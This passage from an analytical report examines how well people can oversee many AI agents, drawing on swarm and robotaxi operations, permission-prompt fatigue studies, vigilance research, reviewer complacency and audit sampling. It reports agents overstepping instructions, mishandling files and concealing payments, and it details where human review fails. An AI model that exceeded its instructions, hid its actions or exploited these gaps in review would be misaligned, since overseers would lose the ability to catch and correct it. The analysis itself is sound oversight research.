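| Whetten and colleagues | 48 | 3.5 bomb robots alone, 2.2 in a pair | Each robot's path, often by hand | Extra robots and people added little |
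| Adams and colleagues | 2 | About 100 vehicles, some simulated | Which group order to give next | Unknown; overload in 3% of estimates |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty | About 43 cars, including idle ones | Answers to the cars' questions | Undisclosed |

The swarm commander could treat dozens of vehicles as one. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. On the day of the visit, a plan with eight group orders covered 91 vehicles. Although the vehicles differed, most could do most jobs, so the software could choose which ones to send.

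This stopped working when differences between vehicles mattered. One commander recalled feeling "red lined" when they could no longer trust the software to choose vehicles. In one case the commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the crew.

Some fleets of agents would meet this condition. Fifty agents that each pay suppliers for a different branch of a firm could share a mandate, which the principal could renew once for all of them. Their behavior would still diverge over time, since each has its own memory and deals with different suppliers. Agents with open-ended goals have little in common even at the start. A principal who renews a research agent, a purchasing agent and a newsletter agent learns almost nothing about one from reviewing another.

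The swarm's missions also followed plans the team had written beforehand and could test in simulation. During the mission, the commander mostly decided when to start the next phase. An agent told to "reduce our purchasing costs" works out its own steps, which is the reason for using an agent. The principal could ask it for a plan at each renewal and later compare the work with the plan, but someone would have to judge whether the plan was good.

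Driverless vehicles can usually stop safely. Aurora told the senator that if no assistant answers, its truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, can also reduce the number of cars in service when its assistants are busy. A slow answer then delays the vehicle without making it less safe, and one person can serve a longer queue. The swarm had less protection. On a windy day, one type of drone began falling soon after launch, while the commander was receiving no data and couldn't call the others back.

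Agents only partly meet this condition. The supplier agent can stop between two payments and cause nothing worse than a late fee. An agent that is halfway through moving customer records to a new system may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. One fleet can include both kinds, so the principal has to know how much harm pausing each agent would do.

The cars also send questions that are ready for a decision, which the assistant can answer without knowing about the car's earlier trips. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, and the assistant approves it or suggests another. According to Waymo's letter, exchanges typically last seconds, and the assistant then returns to a common pool to take the next request from any car.

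An agent's request to approve one payment can work the same way, but renewing an agent's authorization can't, because the principal has to judge what the agent did over the last three months. The principal therefore needs the running example's 5 minutes of recollection for every agent, which a Waymo assistant mostly avoids.

Another difference is who notices the problem. Waymo's assistants wait for a car to ask for help rather than watching the cars for signs of trouble. That works for problems the car can detect, such as an unusual road closure. It doesn't work for a supplier agent whose goal went out of date in February, because the agent won't ask about a problem it hasn't detected.

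### Keeping machines at work

The experiments and the companies all measured how well people kept machines running. Whetten and colleagues counted active robots and the explosives they found, Cummings and Mitchell timed the delays, and Adams and colleagues estimated the strain on the commander. Waymo publishes the number of rides and miles. None of the experiments tested whether an operator would object to a mission that was itself wrong. Cummings and Mitchell's drones took off with their targets already assigned, so an operator could have handled all four drones perfectly even if the list of targets was wrong.

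A high ratio of cars to remote assistants doesn't guarantee that the assistants' answers are right. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant had given it incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The wrong answer kept the car moving, and the number of cars per assistant doesn't show such errors.

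These ratios are at best an upper limit on how many agents a principal can keep supplied with instructions. Noticing that a mandate is wrong takes more attention per agent. If the reviewer with 600 minutes a week took on 100 agents, about as many as the swarm commander had vehicles, each weekly renewal would get 6 minutes. All 100 agents could keep working, but the reviewer would have about a 5% chance of finding a fault in any given one.

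## What happens to a reviewer's judgement as approvals pile up?

The running example assumes that a reviewer stays equally sharp all week. Nobody has tested this for renewals. For action approvals, where people decide far more cases and much faster, the evidence is against it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user for permission before running a command. To measure how often people would refuse a command they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.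 Only the prompt's text had been changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, where an automated classifier decides for the user, and it blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports where the testers and the classifier disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining cells of the table.

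| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little protection beyond the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of the 116 it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands, but they caught 6.

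Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. In real use, according to the same article, people refuse 3% of all permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. Late in a session, testers were therefore hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than people are to refuse an ordinary one in daily work.

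### Approvals in daily use

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so an approval rate that high doesn't prove carelessness. The settings people choose are more telling. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, and in practice such a script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

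*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports involve both). For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves everything inside the script. Accident reports can't show how common the problem is, but these show that a reviewer may read a bad command and still approve it because the prompt leaves out information the reviewer needs.

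### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells the automated alternative, chose the comparison, and published these figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more reserved. It reports that the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it calls the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The two accounts are compatible because the earlier post compares the classifier with a careful reviewer, while the announcement compares it with people who are mostly clicking through. Even the August article recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

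The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval didn't harm them. That probably made them less careful than an owner would be. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, and it's unclear which effect was larger.

The article doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Some of the 143 refusals may have come from people who would have refused a harmless command too, in which case fewer than 13.6% recognized the danger.

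The fall from 17% to 5% is less reliable than the overall figure. Each tester saw one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person fresh and tired. If the command appeared after a set time rather than a set number of prompts, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fast clickers, who might have missed it at the start too. Randomizing the number of prompts before the command would largely remove this problem, but Anthropic doesn't describe how it chose the moment or how many testers fell into each group.

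Anthropic's data from real sessions show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

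Reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But they read plain-language descriptions, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and all their decisions together took under two and a half minutes. The overreach was also milder. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while few let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

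Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. Another 35 participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and received about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which actions each person saw, and Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment. The result is still a warning for principals, who also set rules in advance when they write a mandate. Participants reported feeling highly in control under every design, so a reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence of actual control.

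The 13.6% figure comes from long runs of technical prompts with one dangerous prompt among them, and nobody has run either experiment on renewing mandates. The two experiments therefore don't give a general detection rate for human reviewers.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists have studied a related failure since the Second World War, when British airmen watching radar for submarines missed more and more of them as a patrol went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a laboratory test, described in Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. People watched a clock hand for two hours and pressed a button whenever it jumped two seconds instead of one. The double jumps happened about 12 times per half-hour, or in roughly 0.7% of movements if the hand moved once a second.

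*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of research up to the early 1990s, written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. The review describes this decline, called the vigilance decrement, as the most common finding in the field. Across many tasks, at least half of the loss came within 15 minutes, and the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes. In a study with a more realistic display by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated radar screen with 16 targets for two hours and took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

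The evidence is less consistent for complicated tasks. In one experiment, people who watched three displays at once got worse almost immediately. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Later experiments confirmed that some mental demand can prevent the decline but too much brings it back.

Renewal differs from all of these tasks because the reviewer sets the pace. A jump of the clock hand is over in a second, but a suspicious payment stays in the log, where the reviewer can return to it after a break. The vigilance decrement therefore applies more directly to a principal who watches agents on a live display than to one who reads and judges a record.

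People do worse when they must compare what they see with a standard held in memory than when everything they need is in front of them. This finding may also apply to reading. If so, a reviewer who checks three months of payments against a half-remembered mandate could make the task easier by keeping the mandate open next to the log.

The reviewer in the running example could spread the week's 600 minutes over five days at two hours a day, which is also the length of Mackworth's watch. If the chance of finding a fault fell evenly from 71% in the first review to 50% (a guess) in the twentieth, the reviewer would find the fault in about 12 of twenty faulty mandates instead of 14.

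### Rare faults and the reviewer's threshold

People also miss more signals when signals are rarer, according to several experiments in the National Academies review. People who trained with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in that test. People also miss more signals when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of events.

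The review explains part of this with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing something. A reviewer may have low sensitivity, meaning that good and bad cases look alike to them, or a high criterion, meaning that a case must look very suspicious before they object. The vigilance decrement often comes from a rising criterion rather than falling sensitivity, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with fast events or a heavy memory load.

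A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose every case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless cases and d for faulty ones. If a share p of cases is faulty, a reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should object whenever the impression exceeds

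c = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

With d = 2:

| Share of cases that are faulty | Criterion | Faulty cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% |

This reviewer is equally perceptive in every row and never gets tired. They miss 90% of rare faults because objecting more often would mostly mean objecting to harmless cases. A missed fault usually does more harm than a needless objection. If it does 99 times as much harm, the best criterion at a 1% fault rate drops back to 1.0, and the reviewer misses only 16% of faults but also objects to 16% of harmless cases. Nobody will keep up that rate of objection through hundreds of prompts a day.

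A high criterion probably explains only part of the result. Anthropic's testers had good reason to set one, since after 50 harmless prompts it is sensible to expect another, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But if the planted commands really were clearly dangerous, d should be larger. With d = 4, a reviewer would miss about 20% of dangerous commands if one command in a hundred were dangerous, and the testers missed 86%. Either many testers didn't recognize the danger when they read the commands, or they didn't read them properly.

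Older studies of consent suggest the latter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work in which people accepted dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

Fatigue, habit and a high criterion for refusing would all lower the refusal rate within a session, and Anthropic's experiment can't separate them. The cause matters to a principal because the remedies differ. Rest relieves fatigue, but a habit of clicking "renew" would persist after a break, and a high criterion would come down only if the reviewer had reason to think that faults were more common or more serious. Whatever the cause, harmless cases use up some of the care that the dangerous one needs. In Turan's model,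 a system that sends more cases to a person can therefore be less safe.

The rate of faulty mandates at renewal is unknown. Goals go out of date more readily than a coding agent tries to wipe a disk, so the rate may be well above 1%. Even if one mandate in ten were faulty, the reviewer in the calculation would still miss more than half of the faulty ones.

### Trusting an agent that has worked well

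Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it has been reliable. Unlike fatigue, it can build up over months even when each review is short and the reviewer is well rested, so it is a greater concern for renewals. After four quarterly renewals without trouble, a reviewer may be tempted to rush the fifth.

The best evidence about agents comes from software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from coding agents, for 11,429 reviews in all. Between the earlier and later periods of each person's reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share asking for changes fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Written comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth.

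This could be complacency or a correct response to better agents. Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during those seven months. But they give several reasons to suspect more than rational trust. The proposed changes didn't get smaller. Approval tracked a reviewer's own experience more closely than calendar time, whereas better agents should have affected everyone at about the same time. Reviewers who had worked with several agents became more lenient toward most of them by similar amounts, although the numbers there are small. The same projects approved fewer changes by human programmers over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

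The fall in comments is weaker evidence of less careful review than Yu and colleagues suggest. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely. But reviewers write comments largely to explain what is wrong, so if the code improved, they would write fewer comments even if they were just as careful. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this interval mostly reflects waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading.

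These reviews are closer to renewals than permission prompts are, because the reviewer judges finished work. But the reviewer still doesn't decide whether the agent should keep its powers. To distinguish complacency from deserved trust, someone would have to plant known faults early and late in each reviewer's experience and compare how many the reviewer found each time.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

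Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. A renewal looks more like a plan than a command. It comes up rarely, covers what the agent will do over a period of time, and can be read as ordinary prose. If people review renewals the way they review plans, the fall from 17% to 5% may be the wrong precedent.

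People have good reason to take plans seriously. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers concentrate their supervision in the planning stage because effort there saves effort later. In the survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred check-ins at key milestones, and a scheduled renewal is one such milestone.

But the rejection rate doesn't show what share of flawed plans users caught, because nobody planted bad plans to see whether users would find them. Suppose users rejected only plans with a flaw worth sending back. A 39% rejection rate would then mean that they caught 78% of the flawed plans if half of all plans were flawed, but fewer than half of them if 80% were. Many rejections probably aren't about flaws. Users also steer by sending back sound plans when they prefer another approach, which is easy to do before anyone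 has acted on the plan.

At renewal, the agent has been working for months. Sending back a plan takes a minute, but ending a mandate may leave suppliers unpaid, so the principal has more reason to let the agent continue. Renewal also involves judging past work, and people may rely on the plan for that too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents. When reviewing finished work, participants relied heavily on the plan and treated it as an accurate record of what the agent had done. A principal who does the same could read next quarter's plan carefully and never discover that the agent had departed from the last one.

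The number of renewals could also change how people treat them. Someone who sees two plans a day may think about each one. Nobody has reported whether the 39% figure changes when the same person sees twenty in a row, all in the same format and most of them unobjectionable.

### From approving steps to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without any manual approval, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of turns take less than about 45 seconds.

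Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it suggests that approval without reading isn't always neglect, since a person who stops answering prompts may have decided to focus their attention elsewhere.

The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Someone who approves each step can object at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, so part of the rise may be objections that users would otherwise have made at the prompt. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to stay, and they may have been confident from the beginning. Some interruptions serve purposes other than oversight. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent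 was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success on their hardest tasks doubled.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the 17 developers they interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some noticed trouble only through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 kept tasks small enough to check afterwards, so they may not be typical. The interviews also date from summer 2025, when agents ran for shorter stretches.

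Interrupting an agent works when the person is nearby and the problem is visible. It resembles event-triggered review, with the user's glance at the screen as the trigger, so it can't replace scheduled renewal for agents that run unwatched for weeks. Experience with interrupting may still help a principal judge which agents they can leave alone for longer.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

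The reviewers described so far are tired, habituated or too trusting, but they can still judge a case when they try. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this ability also declines. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practices the work, and the less prepared they are for the rare moment when they must step in. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

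One argument is that people's approvals become less discerning when they hand work to an agent. They stop doing the searching, comparing and doubting that maintained their skills, and they lose track of what is going on because they receive results without taking part in the work. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents will learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even harder.

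The evidence for these steps is uneven. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy doctors who had been working with AI, work on critical thinking among people who use AI tools, and what they call initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For agents in particular, they rely on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues and on first-hand accounts from blogs and Reddit. In one interview, a developer described spending a good deal of time on a change as small as a font size because an agent had written the code.

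None of this evidence, as described, comes from following people who oversee agents and testing whether they get worse at finding faults. The claim that they do is inferred from people who used AI for other work. The training loop is also an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. In the survey reported in *Hedwig*, 12 of the 21 users feared losing their own understanding of the code. This doesn't show how much understanding they lost, if any, and people who notice the problem may be the ones who guard against it.

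The slogan is also wrong about why skill fades. In most of these examples, people would lose skill because they stop doing the work, whether or not they review the results. Careful review might even slow the loss, because it gives the principal some contact with the work. To test the claim as stated, researchers would have to compare people who delegate and review with people who delegate without reviewing.

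Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize, and that agents are improving too fast for anyone to catch up. The first point is sound, but it shows that the task is harder, not that people can't learn it. The February data on interruptions suggest that users change their methods with practice.

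A reviewer deciding on renewals would probably lose some kinds of judgement more than others. The owner of the small manufacturer who hasn't paid a supplier by hand for a year may no longer know what a normal invoice looks like, and may miss a strange one. But the owner still runs the firm and knows that half its purchasing has moved elsewhere. The owner needs that kind of knowledge to judge whether the agent's goal is still right, and delegating to this agent does little to erode it, at least until other agents take over the decisions about purchasing too.

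Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If the illustrative reviewer spent an hour of the weekly attention budget on this practice, 9 hours would remain for renewals, and the maximum number of agents would fall from 20 to 18. If those 18 agents each did a different kind of work, the reviewer would practice each kind about three times a year.

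## Can checking a random sample replace checking every agent?

A principal with 1,000 agents and time for only twenty careful reviews a week could pick twenty agents at random each week and use the results to judge the rest. Auditors, food inspectors and military buyers have long used this method. It can give a good estimate of how a fleet is doing overall, but it reveals very little about any one agent outside the sample.

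Suppose a share p of the fleet is faulty, and a review of a faulty agent finds the fault with probability s. One random review then finds a fault with probability ps, and n reviews find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − ps)^n

FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US food safety agency, uses the same formula with s equal to 1. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the number of reviews is:

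| Share of agents that are faulty | Perfect review | Review that finds 71% of faults | Review that finds 13.6% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 420 | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 59 | 83 | 440 |
| 25% | 11 | 16 | 87 |

The 71% is the running example's figure for a 30-minute review. The 13.6% is the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command. Those testers were approving actions, so the figure may not hold for renewals. At twenty reviews a week, 420 reviews take 21 weeks and 2,200 take more than two years. Under the formula, the same agent can be drawn more than once. In a fleet of 1,000, a principal who never reviewed the same agent twice would need about 360 reviews instead of 420.

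Auditors call the gap between the columns nonsampling risk. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard for audits of US public companies, distinguishes this risk, which includes failing to recognize an error in a document the auditor has examined, from sampling risk, which comes from looking at only some of the items. According to the standard, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That looks too optimistic for people who review agents, given how they perform on approvals. A reviewer who finds 13.6% of faults needs to check about seven times as many cases as a perfect one, so better reviews could help more than a bigger sample.

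Sampling works best on widespread faults. If a model update spoiled 300 of the 1,000 agents, a single week's twenty reviews would have a 99% chance of revealing the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research to check whether they understand it, and a failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work. If a quarter of such audits would end in failure, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. At a failure rate of 5%, it would take 90. This is only true if auditors recognize every failure. If they recognized 71%, they would need 24 audits instead of 17. Bodkin and colleagues would use random selection to follow trends, but they think auditors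 also need warning signs to find rare failures early.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose this week's twenty reviews find no faults. If 196 of the 1,000 agents were faulty, a reviewer who finds 71% of faults would still have a 5% chance of this result. A clean week therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about a fifth of the agents are faulty. After a clean quarter, with 260 reviews, the limit falls to about 16 agents, provided the fleet hasn't changed in the meantime.

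Auditors look up such limits in tables. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, a sample of 300 items with no deviations gives an upper limit of 1.0%, and a single deviation raises it to 1.6%. These limits hold only if the auditor notices every deviation in the sample.

The items also have to be chosen at random. Under GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which guides audits of US federal agencies, auditors who hand-pick items may draw conclusions only about those items. A principal who reviews the twenty most suspicious agents may well find more faults than a random sample would, but can't use the result to estimate how many of the other 980 are faulty.

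### Twenty careful reviews or a thousand glances

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 agents are faulty. A reviewer who checks every agent each week has 36 seconds for each. The first 5 minutes of a review are unproductive, so the reviewer signs all 1,000 renewals and finds none of the 10 faulty agents.

Twenty half-hour reviews a week include a faulty agent about once every five weeks and find its fault about once every seven weeks. This is clearly a better use of the time than checking every agent. But a particular faulty agent has only a 2% chance of being reviewed in a given week and a 1.4% chance of having its fault found, so it runs for about 70 weeks on average before that happens. The chance of finding the fault within a quarter is 17%.

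Reviewing every agent once, in random order, before starting again would shorten the average wait from 70 weeks to about 46. But an agent reviewed early in a round is then safe from random review until the next round, which may be most of a year away.

A wait of 46 weeks may be acceptable for an agent that sends a newsletter to an old mailing list, but hardly for one that can empty the firm's bank account. Random sampling is weakest against faults that are both rare and severe, because it gives the one agent that could ruin the firm the same chance of being checked as each of the other 999.

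The sample also gives the principal no grounds for renewing the 980 mandates that nobody reviewed. If the evidence suggests that 1% of the fleet is faulty, the principal can reasonably bet that any one of those agents is sound. That may be a good bet for low-stakes agents whose mistakes are easy to undo, but it is a judgement about how much loss to tolerate, made without looking at the agent's goal, record or powers. The small manufacturer can't learn from reviews of twenty other agents whether its supplier agent is still doing a job the firm needs. In manufacturing, too, only inspecting every item can ensure that each one meets the standard, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*. Even reviewing every agent wouldn't ensure that they are all sound, since reviewers miss faults.

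### Acceptance sampling in factories

The US military used acceptance sampling to test bullets during the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have led to disaster in battle. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws n items at random from a lot (a batch) and accepts the whole lot if no more than c of them are defective.

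NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes a plan in which an inspector checks a random sample of 52 items from each lot and accepts the lot if no more than 3 are defective. The inspector accepts 99.8% of lots in which 1% of items are defective, 74% of lots with 5% defective and 22% of lots with 10% defective. If the inspector rejects a lot, someone checks every remaining item and replaces the defective ones.

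Applying this plan to the 1,000 agents would take 2.6 weeks of half-hour reviews. If 10 agents were faulty, the fleet would almost certainly pass, and any faulty agents outside the sample would keep running. This is how the plan is meant to work, because a buyer who chooses it has decided to tolerate 1% defective. But NIST's figures assume that reviewers find every fault. A reviewer who finds 71% of faults would pass a fleet with 100 faulty agents about half the time, instead of 22% of the time.

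A failed sample would be a bigger problem, because reviewing the remaining 948 agents would take the reviewer 474 hours, spread over 47 weeks. A principal who adopts this rule has to be ready to pause the whole fleet, because otherwise a failed sample would have no effect.

Under the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), each batch to be sampled should, as far as practicable, contain items of one type made under essentially the same conditions. Fifty supplier agents with the same model and instructions might count as one batch, but agents with unrelated jobs would not.

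Inspection also becomes stricter when results are bad. If inspectors reject two of five consecutive lots, they switch to a tighter plan, and they return to the normal one after accepting five in a row. A principal could similarly shift reviews toward a group of similar agents that has recently done badly.

Under this standard, the buyer may reject any defective item, even one from an accepted lot, and may inspect every item, rather than only a sample, for critical defects, such as those that would make the product unsafe. The equivalent for agents would be to review every mandate under which one fault could do intolerable harm.

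### Discovery sampling in auditing

Auditors use discovery sampling when they expect errors to be very rare. They choose the highest error rate they could tolerate and draw a sample large enough that it would probably contain an error if the true rate were that high. If they find none, they infer that the true rate is lower, as AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes. With a tolerable rate of 1% and 95% confidence, a perfect reviewer would need to check 299 cases, as shown in the table above.

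The US health department's inspector general has used random samples to check health-care providers that reached civil settlements with the government. According to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, some older agreements required a review of 50 randomly chosen paid claims. According to *Summary of New CIA Claims Review Procedures*, if net overpayments were less than 5% of the money in the sample, the provider needed no further audit work that year. At 5% or more, the provider faced a larger sample and a "systems review", which traced each wrong claim back through the process that produced it. More recent agreements use 100 claims and have no threshold. The provider repays any overpayment in the sample and considers whether the results call for more sampling.

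A 5% tolerance makes some sense for overpayments, because the provider can repay them, but much less sense for agents that could delete a customer database.

Under these agreements, if the provider can't produce the records for a claim, the claim counts as an error and the reviewer may not replace it with another. A principal should likewise count an agent with a missing log as faulty, because replacing it with an agent that is easier to review would make the fleet look more reliable than it is.

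It also helps to decide in advance what to do after a bad result. A principal who finds one fault in twenty reviews may be tempted to sample twenty more agents, hoping the fault will look like an exception. GAO considers it generally inappropriate to enlarge a sample after an unexpected result unless the auditor planned for it. The older health-care agreements met this condition because they specified beforehand what would trigger the second sample.

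### Following a fault to its cause

The systems review may be the most useful idea for a principal to borrow, because many agents share a model, a prompt or a set of instructions. Suppose the ten faulty agents got their fault from one instruction template. A principal who corrects only the sampled agents finds each faulty one after about 70 weeks on average. If the principal instead checks every agent built on the template as soon as one proves faulty, all ten are found after about seven and a half weeks on average.

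This requires time and a record of which agents share which parts. If 400 agents used the template, fully reviewing them all would take 200 hours, although a reviewer who knows what to look for could probably check each one much faster.

The Department of Defense's 1989 edition of its standard has a similar rule for lots inspected during production. If the sample reaches the rejection number before the lot is complete, the producer must find and correct the cause before starting a new lot. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors ordinarily consider the implications of fraud more broadly than those of an honest mistake. Likewise, a principal should ask more questions about an agent that concealed a payment than about one that misread an invoice.

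Shared causes also make the formula too optimistic, because it assumes that each review of a faulty agent has an independent 71% chance of catching the fault. If ten agents have the same fault and the reviewer doesn't recognize it in one, they will probably miss it in the others too. In the extreme case, the reviewer either always recognizes the fault or never does, so there is a 29% chance that they will miss it however many agents they sample.

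### Sampling powerful agents more heavily

In a stratified sample, the reviewer divides the fleet into groups and draws at random within each. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents can move large sums or delete records, and the other 950 can do little damage. An ordinary random sample of 20 agents a week would miss all 50 in more than a third of weeks. A stratified sample of the same size, drawn in proportion to group size, would always include one of them.

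The principal can also sample the powerful group more heavily. If ten of the twenty weekly reviews go to the 50 powerful agents, a faulty one runs for about 7 weeks on average before a review catches it, instead of 70. A faulty agent among the other 950 runs for about 133 weeks. If faults are equally common in both groups, the reviewer finds the most dangerous faulty agents much sooner, though no more faulty agents in total.

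When powerful agents are sampled more heavily than ordinary ones, the raw fault rate is misleading. Suppose ten reviews of powerful agents find one fault and ten reviews of ordinary agents find none. Applying that rate of one in twenty to the whole fleet would give an estimate of 50 faulty agents. But each powerful agent in the sample represents only five agents, so a better estimate is 5, or 7 after allowing for faults the reviewer misses.

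*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to episodes of agent work. Software scores every episode, people check a random selection, and their results correct the software's average. The estimate is unbiased even if the software's predictions are poor, as long as the evaluator fixes each episode's chance of selection beforehand and selects episodes independently. But the method treats the human verdict as correct, so it can't correct for faults that reviewers miss.

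### Random checks as a deterrent

Random checks can also prevent faults if the fear of being caught makes somebody behave better. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector checks whether another party follows the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as soon and as surely as possible.

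In a simple version, the inspectee gains g from an undetected violation and loses L if caught. With a chance q of inspection and a chance s that an inspection finds the violation, breaking the rule doesn't pay if

qs × L > (1 − qs) × g

With twenty reviews a week for 1,000 agents, the chance of detection, qs, is about 1.4%, so the penalty has to be about 70 times the gain to deter cheating. For someone tempted to have an agent pay a false $1,000 invoice, that is about $70,000. If the evidence stays in the agent's log for a quarter, the chance of detection rises to 17%, and a penalty of about $5,000 would be enough.

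Whoever is being inspected must also be unable to predict the checks. Someone who knows that an agent has already been reviewed this round can misuse it with little risk of being caught until the next round.

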